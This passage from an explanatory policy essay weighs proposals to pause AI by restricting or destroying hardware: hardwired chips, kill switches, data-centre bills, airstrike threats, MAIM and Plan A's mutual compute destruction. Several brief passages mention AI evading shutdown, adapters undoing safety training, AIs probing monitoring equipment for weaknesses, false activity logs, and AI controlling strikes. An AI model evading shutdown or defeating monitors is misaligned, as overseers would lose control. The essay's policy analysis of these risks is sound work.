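Chips could be limited more or less strictly. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the chips would have a limited ability to perform certain operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also make them run only models that had passed safety standards. In the strictest version, which Holliday and two Berkeley colleagues mention in Mint, each chip would have one approved model built permanently into its circuits.

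Chips with an AI model built into the hardware already exist. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto company Taalas, describes the company's first product, the HC1, which has a small language model from Meta etched into the silicon. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. It draws about 200 watts and needs neither liquid cooling nor high-bandwidth memory.

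The HC1's model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it fills a chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. A data centre could accommodate that many, but few customers would buy 125 chips that can only ever run one model when a better model is likely to appear within months.

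The pause would remove that worry, because if nobody could train new leading models, a chip built around an existing one would keep its value for years. Its owners would have a reason to want the pause to continue, since a new model would make their chips obsolete. Krueger's plan would not create such supporters. But the companies whose models were approved could charge what they liked, and the professors warn in Mint that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

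A built-in model is also hard to correct. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in the model after a manufacturer had made a million chips, the owners would have to replace the chips or rely on other software to catch the problem. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small add-ons that change how a model behaves. A developer could use an adapter to repair the model, but somebody else could use one to undo its safety training, so regulators would need a rule about who may load them.

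### Retiring the old chips

Until there were enough of the new chips, governments would have to find and register nearly all the old ones and check that nobody was training on them. The group thinks large-scale cheating would be very difficult. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and it would be hard to do that while pretending the chips were being used for something else.

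Owners would then retire the old chips. A few might remain in what the professors call scientific preserves, where researchers from different countries could train models openly under international supervision. The group has studied only the case in which the United States and China both want a pause if each can confirm that the other is complying. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might get China interested.

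The main attraction is that the economy could still use AI. Governments would be asking companies to buy a different kind of chip, which is easier to accept than having no chips. The plan also avoids the treaty's problem with growing stocks, because new chips would add to the world's capacity for inference but not for training, and training capacity would fall as the old chips went out of use.

The problem for Krueger is that the factories would survive. If the agreement collapsed, within months they could probably resume making chips that can train AI. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory might delay them somewhat, since its makers would have closed many production lines if the chips made under the agreement did not need it. But the delay would be much shorter than if the factories were gone.

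The proposal's other weakness is that algorithms could keep improving. The professors say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the threefold annual improvement continued for ten years, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take less than 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under a week. This calculation is pessimistic, since progress would surely slow without big clusters for testing new ideas. Even so, the proposal looks incomplete without something like the treaty's research ban.

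The new chips might even speed up that research by making it cheap to use existing models to search for better training methods. The new chips could not be used to train successors to those models, but anyone who had kept some of the old chips could apply whatever methods the models found.

### Buterin's temporary cut

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to get ready. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would limit computing power only if liability was not enough.

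In the most developed version, large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that shut it down unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the three bodies could switch them all off but could not let only one country's machines run. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

Unlike the hardwired pause, Buterin's cut could stop most copies of a model already in use if it turned out to be dangerous. The signatories would do this by refusing to sign. Their refusal would also stop hospitals, banks and everyone else from using AI on that hardware, which is a good reason to keep the cut short.

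Existing machines lack the special chip, so governments would have to replace or modify a vast amount of hardware before the switch was useful. Owners would also regain all their computing power when the one- or two-year pause ended, which is Krueger's objection to short pauses in general.

### The data centre moratorium bill

American legislators have taken up milder versions of these ideas. Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the companion bill in the House. The bill would stop all construction of AI data centres in the country. It covers any site used for AI "at scale" and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 10,000 chips, so the threshold is clearly not aimed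 at the small groups of chips that worry Scher and colleagues.

Besides banning construction, the bill forbids upgrading existing data centres. This would probably prevent owners from replacing old chips with new ones, although the bill does not define upgrading. It also bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. American chip designers would have few lawful customers left at home or abroad, while Huawei could still sell its own chips.

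The moratorium would end when Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly lifted it. One law would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, partly to ensure they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others would cover jobs, electricity bills, the climate, union labour and the right of local communities to refuse a data centre. Many people with no opinion about superintelligence could support such a bill.

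People who want the hardware gone would still object mainly that the bill leaves the installed chips running, so companies could keep training more capable systems. Congress could also meet many of the conditions, such as those on wages and electricity prices, without making AI any safer.

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. That month, Noor reported in the Guardian article *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the bill was "highly unlikely to pass", particularly with the Trump administration promoting rapid growth in AI. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

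### Bills to ban superintelligence

Sanders's other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets the AI itself. He and Representative Casar announced it on 23 September 2026, three weeks after Sanders first suggested the idea and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. The bill would also commit the government to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

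People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, and the agency could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

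The agency would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", meaning the AI software. The summary does not call for destroying any chips. The government might acquire a data centre through forfeiture, but only as a punishment for breaking the law, and it could then sell the machines to a company that obeyed the rules.

The bill's reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. One of its definitions covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than far exceeding humans at nearly everything. Today's leading models already match people at many mental tasks, so a strict agency might conclude that some products now on sale are illegal, while a lenient one might decide that nothing yet qualifies. The sponsors should settle this in the text, because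 it could determine whether most of the AI industry is legal.

A supporter of dismantling would object that the ban applies to a result, and that a developer may not know it has produced that result until training is over. Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation for this reason. The bill's pause on advanced AI would reduce the danger for a time, but once the agency was running, it would have to decide which new models were safe to build. Companies would be pressing it to approve their models and would have all their chips ready to use.

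The bill remains in committee and faces the same January deadline. It is unlikely to pass in this Congress, but Sanders has put a ban on superintelligence into a form legislators can vote on.

Alex Sobel's bill in the British parliament would also outlaw superintelligence. Bills from individual members seldom become law unless the government supports them or gives them time, so this one's main use for now is probably to make ministers explain their position. A British law would cover very little of the world's AI hardware, and there is little reason to expect other countries to follow.

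### Local moratoria

Restrictions on data centres have had more success locally. Since August 2025, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have passed temporary bans on building them. By March 2026 at least 11 states were considering similar measures, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Noor cites. More than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a national moratorium in December 2025. The movement crosses party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, have both campaigned against data centres, according to Axios.

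A town's ban on data centres has almost no effect on AI development, because a company can build in the next county. If many states passed similar bans, companies would face delays and higher costs, and would probably build more data centres abroad. No town or state has authority over chips already running elsewhere.

Most of the opposition to data centres is about higher electricity bills, the water used for cooling, and pollution from generators, rather than superintelligence. When a February 2026 poll asked Americans which of two data-centre issues worried them more, they chose utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it. In March the Trump administration had technology executives pledge to protect households from higher bills. Critics called the pledges unenforceable, but if companies did start paying the full cost of their power and water, many current opponents might drop their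 objections and leave the campaign against superintelligence with far fewer allies.

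## The case for destruction as a threat between states

Governments might never have to destroy any hardware if every state believed that the others would destroy its data centres for breaking the rules. The treaty from Scher and colleagues already depends on something like this, since inspections achieve little unless governments will act on what they find. Yudkowsky described the necessary action plainly in a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine.

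### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He argued that six months was far too short, because learning to make superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every new chip sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

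The article's best-known passage is about countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services found such a country building a computing cluster, the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. The article soon came up at a White House press briefing.

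Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether this counted as enforcing a treaty. One pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed it. Another replied that a state openly flouting the Biological Weapons Convention might also face military action, after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only their members and that threatening an outsider would be extraordinary. But he thought a plan that needed every country's signature was impossible, and that letting countries opt out would defeat the purpose if one country could build something that kills everyone.

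Whether threatening airstrikes makes sense depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and how much it would raise the risk of war, and nobody has good numbers for either. Another reader said the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but was insane for anyone who put it below 20%. That doesn't follow, because if the threat cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% and raised the chance of nuclear war by two percentage points, most people would accept it.

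The same reader was thinking mainly of the United States bombing China, which would indeed be close to suicidal. But in Yudkowsky's proposal, China helps enforce the ban. A coalition that included both countries could threaten almost any other, but the article offers no good way to deal with either of them if it refused to join.

### The charge of advocating violence

Many people took the article as a call for violence, and some quoted Yudkowsky as wanting to "nuke" data centres, which he had not written. He replied at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He accepts that his treaty rests on force, as all law does. But he argues that lawful force, unlike the violence of a stranger with a grudge, can be predicted and avoided, because it comes from a short list of known sources whose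 rules people can learn and obey. In the same way, a country could avoid the airstrike by not building the data centre.

Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes partly because critics would otherwise have said he had forgotten that somebody must enforce a treaty. His more important reason was that a threat only deters a government that understands it. He thinks wars have started because a leader missed a warning, and he offers Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 as a possible example. According to the account he cites, Hitler read Britain's messages himself and mistook diplomatic politeness for weakness.

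A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing and had the embassy in London supply translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the commenter is right, the example is less encouraging for Yudkowsky, because clearer wording might not have persuaded a government that understood the threat but did not believe it.

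Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the data centre terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless it closed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons by the enforcers. He once spoke of a hypothetical treaty under which the two powers would use them, but has since withdrawn the remark and apologised.

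This is a fair answer to people who accuse him of encouraging bombers and arsonists, but a weaker one to people who object to the risk of war. The North Korean government could avoid the missile strike by obeying, but the technicians in the building have no say in that decision, and neither do the people of Seoul, who would be in danger if the government retaliated.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

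*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes a threat that great powers could make against each other without a treaty. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

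States would have strong reasons to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state in control of a superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power". It would probably first have to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, which the paper admits is a high bar, though it suggests several ways to do so. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would also endanger its rivals. Sabotage is fairly easy, because large data centres are hard to hide and full of delicate equipment. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence, so the powers might restrain each other without a formal agreement.

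Rivals could start by spying on a project to learn how far it had got, then secretly sabotage it, for example through insiders, some of them blackmailed, who tampered with the model. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks. The last step would be physical strikes on the data centres and on the infrastructure and supply chain behind them, as DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* (2025) explains. At each step, the government under attack could still back down.

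Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to describe this ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want some openness about what data centres are doing, to protect harmless projects from attack. Because states cannot reliably deter terrorists, Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to track advanced chips. Rivals can welcome each other's tracking, just as the United States wants Russia to know where Russian nuclear material is.

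The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a government would have to act on less certain evidence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody would recognize. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government has to attack before anything obvious has happened, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence. That is hard to judge because commercial AI improves every few months without clearly crossing a line. The government may start a war over an ordinary commercial improvement, or wait for certainty and act too late. Openness about AI development would help, but the leading country has the least reason to offer it.

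Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project. A developer that loses one data centre may have copies of the model elsewhere and can rent other chips. A state would have to attack repeatedly or very widely to hold a determined rival back for years.

*To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MAIM is unrealistic because the AI race gives each side more reason to strike first at the other's AI infrastructure. The post recommends making AI systems harder to disable, much as companies protect their networks against hackers. This would reduce the incentive to strike first, but it would also undo MAIM, which only works while data centres are easy to damage. A country that expected to win the race would want to protect its data centres anyway. It would also have ordinary military reasons to do so, since Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Fortune's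 *Data centers* news page.

Kokotajlo's group sketches a one-sided campaign of this kind as Plan B, an alternative in *AI 2040*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sums it up as fighting China, with the United States sabotaging rival projects to gain some time. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes a similar proposal to the Center for a New American Security, but the entry is AI-generated and may misstate what the centre recommended. Plan B is weak as deterrence because China could not avoid the attacks by behaving well. It would therefore have strong reasons to hide its projects and sabotage American ones.

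### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends, makes the threat of destruction part of an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the main terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and move those to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect.

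Such deals can break down. Alexander mentions the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres while the deal holds, so a race that restarted in the mid-2030s would be far faster than the one the deal stopped. The group therefore wants each power to be able to destroy the AI hardware the other has added since signing. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

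The United States and China could each design their chips to need a regular encrypted message from the other country to keep running. If either government stopped sending messages, the other's chips would stop working. Nobody would get hurt, but politicians might reasonably worry that an engineer could find a way to keep the chips running without the messages.

The other, much cruder way is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power could send troops across a border to seize the other's machines. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo predicts that the staff would wreck their own chips to keep them out of enemy hands, so the owner would lose them either way. He thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing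 in Northern Virginia, where many American data centres are now. He would use both methods in case one failed.

Kokotajlo wants any government that starts the destruction to suffer heavy losses itself, so that none would do it over a tariff. In his example, a company is developing AI that learns continuously on the job and might defeat existing safety techniques. A rival government would find out, complain and perhaps threaten sanctions. It would destroy the data centres only if it feared the new AI more than the loss of its own hardware. Kokotajlo expects companies to drop projects that terrify other countries but continue with those that worry them only a little.

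Buterin likes this feature. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the arrangement would let any of a few powers bring on a "global compute winter", but none could switch off its enemies' hardware while keeping its own running. His own proposal for a temporary cut in computing power has the same property.

The host countries might not agree. One critic Mowshowitz quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, particularly if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when their governments have interests of their own. Kokotajlo replies that another country could take Canada's place. He says hosts would get money and perhaps part-ownership, and that Mongolia, which has no AI industry,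 might be delighted. Hosts would also gain leverage over the great powers, since they could destroy the data centres themselves. He sees that as a selling point, but it also means that a change of government in Mongolia could put the agreement at risk.

### Detecting a breach and acting in time

The most careful criticism of the threat comes from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) sets out three challenges: detecting a breach, destroying the hardware quickly and being willing to do it. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A and commented on a draft of it.

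Detection has to be fast because, with so much hardware available, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) might take only days. Inspectors who needed several days to notice it might be too late. Even if they caught it halfway, the cheating state could already have copied its models and new algorithms to a safe place, and would be well ahead when everybody started rebuilding. It would also have tampered with the monitoring equipment beforehand, and by the 2030s a government might have millions of expert-level AIs to search that equipment for weaknesses. Davidson suggests making AIs everywhere refuse such work, though he admits this is difficult because the people who strengthen the equipment also need to study its weaknesses.

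Kokotajlo relies on openness here. Under Plan A, research data centres publish a running log of what they are doing, which rival companies, foreign governments and academics can read. This is clearly better than monthly visits by an auditor, but it helps less against a cheat who has learned to publish a false log. Such a cheat would still need to divert a great many chips from customers or declared research, and somebody would probably notice the shortage, but perhaps not within days.

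The other government would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them. A cheat that had planned ahead might have disabled the locks on its chips. It could also disrupt the other government's forces and fly in troops to hold the sites. Davidson proposes banning a country's armed forces from going near its own data centres or the country that hosts them. Mongolia is not very far from the American bases in South Korea, so even this ban could be hard to negotiate.

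A third power makes deterrence harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and some within America's, the United States could no longer stop a European breach by itself and would have to trust China to help. Worse, China and Europe could cheat together. Plan A is meant to let several countries reach the frontier of AI, so its success would probably create this problem.

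### Why China might not carry out the threat

Davidson worries most about whether a country would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, if the United States broke the deal, China would have to strike first, destroying American data centres as punishment, knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. The United States would have little reason to hold back, since its own data centres would already be gone. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from striking first would therefore keep China from enforcing the agreement.

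In Forethought's example, which uses the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's AI computing power, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. China therefore has a little more than half as much as the United States. Each country also has some hardware in "cold storage", which the threat does not cover. This reserve matches what the country had before the deal, so the United States has 80% of the total reserve and China has 8%.

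If both powers carried out the threat, only the reserves would remain, and the ratio of Chinese to American computing power would fall from about 1:2 to 1:10. China would have wrecked a large part of its own economy and ended up much further behind. If it joined the race instead, it would keep its hardware and the 1:2 ratio.

The other side would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because a cheating state could soon use surviving robots to replace its factories and surviving factories to replace its chips. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special economic zones within the rival's reach, and Davidson expects these to make up most of the physical economy by then. A few days of hesitation might be enough for the cheating state to win, but Davidson thinks the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far more intense than Nvidia's, which persuaded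 the American government to lift export controls on its chips.

The ratio matters less than it seems, although the example makes a good case that China would hesitate. If the United States had a secret head start and needed only a week to reach superintelligence, China would probably lose with half as much computing power. After mutual destruction China would be further behind, but the race would be much slower because the reserves would be tiny compared with what the two countries had lost. China is very good at building things and could use that time to rebuild. A Chinese government that expected the United States to dominate it within days would therefore have a selfish reason to act. The threat is much weaker against an alarming but ambiguous breach, because China might still hope to catch up or believe that the AI was safe.

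The same figures also make the threat more credible when the United States makes it. If China cheated, mutual destruction would take the United States from less than twice China's computing power to ten times as much. An American president who carried out the threat would still wreck the economy, but would widen the country's lead over China. Chinese negotiators would surely notice this, and might demand a larger reserve before signing.

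Kokotajlo admits that somebody could call the bluff. He imagines an American president who is keen on AI taking office after several good years. Researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are only half convinced, but they don't want to ruin their economies over a disaster that will probably not happen, so the United States goes ahead.

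He answers that this would still be much better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the danger, and other governments would stand aside only if they thought the risk fairly low. They might be wrong. Kokotajlo says his group's greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and that anyone who is really afraid of this should prefer Plan S, the shutdown. That is a large concession to people like Krueger, who don't trust governments to recognise the danger in time.

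Davidson suggests that states could prevent hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a breach, without asking a human. A state that cheated could then no longer hope that the other side would hesitate. But one false alarm could destroy most of both countries' economies. Governments would also be giving AI control of bombers during a pause they had agreed to because they didn't trust AI. Neither power seems likely to accept this.

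### Whether exposed data centres invite an attack

Friedman doubts that deliberately making data centres vulnerable would keep the peace. Military planners have long worried about weapons that an enemy could destroy on the ground, because in a crisis each side may feel it has to strike before it loses them. Vulnerable data centres could create similar pressure. If war over Taiwan looked likely, China might decide to destroy the undefended American data centres on its border before the fighting started. Forethought adds that a country planning to cheat would prepare in advance to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovered the cheating.

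Kokotajlo replies that retaliation would deter such an attack except in an emergency. If the two powers did fight, he would rather they fought over chips in Mongolia than fired missiles at each other's homelands. He calls this an "off-ramp from World War III", though he concedes that it could still lead to such a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want remote sites and an agreed ladder of escalation for much the same reason.

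The first-strike problem is also less severe than with nuclear missiles, where a surprise attack is tempting because it might leave the enemy unable to hit back. If China wrecked every American chip in Mongolia, the United States could still retaliate by sending troops into Canada and by stopping the messages that kept Chinese chips running. The first-strike risk would grow as armies came to rely on AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs in the late 2030s, and by then an attack on a country's data centres might well disable its armed forces too.

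### Limiting the hardware so that there is less to destroy

Davidson leans towards a plan that would depend much less on the threat of destruction. Governments would agree to ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, the countries would race with roughly the hardware they had at the start, and any country that wanted more would need years to build it.

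He also thinks it is safer to limit hardware first, because a government can allow more later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route. If it instead built data centres first and then found that it could not reliably monitor or destroy them, it would have to tear down a huge and profitable industry, which few governments would be willing to do.

Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own for several reasons. Troops can destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He suspects that new methods are more likely than larger versions of old ones to break existing safety techniques. Plentiful chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in ordinary language that people can read. A safe design that needed ten times as much computing power would be a nuisance under Plan A but nearly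 unusable under a freeze. Better software is also easier to steal than hardware, so a freeze would help covert projects more. Davidson suggests tailoring the best software to the hardware in legal data centres, so that it would run badly on anyone else's chips.

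## The case against removing the hardware

Krueger, Scher and Kokotajlo disagree about what to do with the chips, but all three want governments to control AI hardware far more tightly than they do now. Some opponents think this control would be more dangerous than AI itself. Others object to the cost, to losing cures and defences, or to the advantage China might gain. Some don't believe AI threatens humanity.

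### Liberty and power

One opponent is an expert on the calculations behind training and inference who played a leading role in advising the American government on export controls for AI chips. This critic accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but rejects the usual description of the choice, in which humanity gives up a little time and escapes a large risk. Somebody has to enforce the delay, and whoever controls the world's computing power could use it to make their own rule permanent. The critic thinks this is especially likely while democracy is weakening in so many countries, and that a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction because of the suffering it might cause.

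Supporters of chip controls point out that governments have controlled uranium for decades without becoming police states. The critic replies that uranium can be controlled without monitoring how most people use it. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a power station isn't diverting any without knowing what people do with the electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity, since its owner can use it for almost anything, so an inspector searching for dangerous uses has to look at what people are doing. The critic spent many months looking for a technical method that would block only the risky uses and keep nearly everyone else's work private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic still supports some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but thinks the danger grows with the severity of the controls.

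Keep the Future Human, a website that opposes building superintelligence, defends the uranium comparison on the grounds that large amounts of computing power are also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips also have an advantage over uranium, because manufacturers can build security into them, as they do with phones that install only approved software and become useless if stolen. This shows that governments could control who uses a chip, but not that they could tell a dangerous use from a harmless one without looking at what the chip is running. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) warns that such mechanisms endanger privacy, invite abuse of power, and might mainly protect companies' intellectual property. Tom's Hardware points out that a criminal who took over the kill switches could also shut down legitimate users' chips.

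In July 2026 Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten to readers who had called Plan A a global panopticon, which he thinks is an exaggeration. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and let inspectors in. Alexander compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register, prove that their premises are secure and submit to inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14 and nobody thinks the rules have made the country a dictatorship. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

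He concedes three costs, and calls them substantial:

- The chip industry would go from having an average regulatory burden to being one of the most heavily regulated industries in America, at about the 95th percentile.
- If production of phones and laptops were heading for twice its current level, governments might have to tax them for a while, until manufacturers had redesigned the chips so that they couldn't train AI.
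- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run.

Alexander also argues that much of the surveillance already exists. In January the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and check the physical security of their customers' customers, and hardly anyone noticed. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent chatbot posts. The company decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada.

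The medicines comparison works well for who owns the chips, but less well for what people do with them. A pharmacist's record that somebody bought Xanax reveals one fact about that person, whereas a government with access to their AI conversations could learn nearly everything about them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the most specific critique of Plan A on this point, notes that the plan would put optical taps in data centres through which officials could read almost anything that passed through an AI model. The plan requires some chips to run without keeping users' data, but limits them worldwide to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The limit for chips without such privacy is 100 billion, a million times as high. In a society that used AI for business, engineering and politics, this access would give any government extraordinary power.

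Owners of powerful home computers worry that a ban would eventually cover their machines. One of Alexander's readers, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, builds machines from old server parts and expects to be able to afford today's best chips eventually. Another predicts that manufacturers will design a chip that falls just outside the legal definition, and that this chip will become the cheapest way to train AI. Regulators would then keep widening the definition until it covered nearly every computer. For now this seems unlikely. A third reader looked into renting out a gaming graphics card for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that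 training needs, so these readers have more reason to worry about the 2030s than about the present.

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, argues that states, not businesses, have committed most of history's horrors. He doesn't see how taking power from AI companies and giving it to governments would help. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes him and replies that the American president can already take control of an AI company under emergency powers or block its products with export controls. That is true, but a president who did so would face court challenges and angry voters, and might lose. A control that engineers had already installed would be much easier to misuse.

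The argument about liberty is weaker against dismantling than against the milder plans, because without AI chips there are no AI conversations for officials to read. One of Plan A's authors, replying to the critique, conceded that only Plan S, the full shutdown, could seriously claim to be less frightening in this respect. A commenter went further, saying that nothing short of Plan S could avoid concentrating power. The commenter argued that any plan that protects the public has a close variant that doesn't, and that the governments in charge would always prefer that variant. For example, they could keep Plan A's monitoring and drop its privacy rules.

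The commenter's point holds only partly, because Plan S leaves the data centres running. Krueger's plan would shut them down, so it avoids the problem more completely, but only if governments give up their own chips too. An army that secretly kept a large data centre would have powerful AI when nobody else had any, which would be a very dangerous concentration of power. Governments would also have to register the chips before collecting them, and From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* warns that states rarely document something in detail and then leave it alone. Its author nonetheless thinks that neutral limits on hardware would intrude on individual rights much less than limits on software or research, and would accept such hardware limits as a compromise in theory, but doesn't expect to get them in practice.

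### What the world would lose

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Dismantling the hardware would end most of this business. The losses would be the equipment companies have already bought and whatever AI would have produced with it. The spending would not be a loss, because the money, engineers and electricity would go to other uses.

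Compensating the owners of the chips would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. At that rate, the performance of a $34,000 H100 from 2022 would cost about $8,000 now, and replacing the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents would cost about $400 billion. Paying the 2022 price for all of them would cost $1.7 trillion. The owners actually paid something in between. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates the spending on each chip model, which governments could use as a starting point.

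This leaves out the buildings, power equipment and factories. It also leaves out future profits, which would be far larger than everything else. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in that quarter, so ten years at the same rate would come to $2.6 trillion. Governments might not have to pay for lost profits. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating the brewers. But AI companies can afford a stronger legal challenge than the brewers could, and a government that wanted their cooperation would be wise to offer them some compensation.

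If governments banned AI before offering to buy the chips at the market price, that price would already have collapsed, because the chips would have few legal uses left. This would save taxpayers a lot of money, but owners would feel robbed and some would hide their chips. Krueger's suggestion of paying well above the market price for stray chips makes more sense if that means the price before the ban.

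Sastry and colleagues discussed a milder version, in which a government would buy most of the leading chips at fair market value and keep them in a "compute reserve". From the New World calls this nationalisation and argues that paying the manufacturers does not reduce the waste that comes with a state-run industry. That objection is reasonable if the government wants to run the chips, but weaker if it intends to scrap them.

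Without compensation, most of the loss would fall on the shareholders and lenders of the American cloud companies that own most of the chips. Many of the shareholders are pension funds, so ordinary savers would lose money too. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips but would lose their whole business, since they sell little besides AI. Taiwan would probably suffer more for its size than any other rich economy, because it depends so heavily on TSMC. With compensation, taxpayers, mainly American ones, would pay instead, but Taiwanese workers who lost their jobs would still need new ones.

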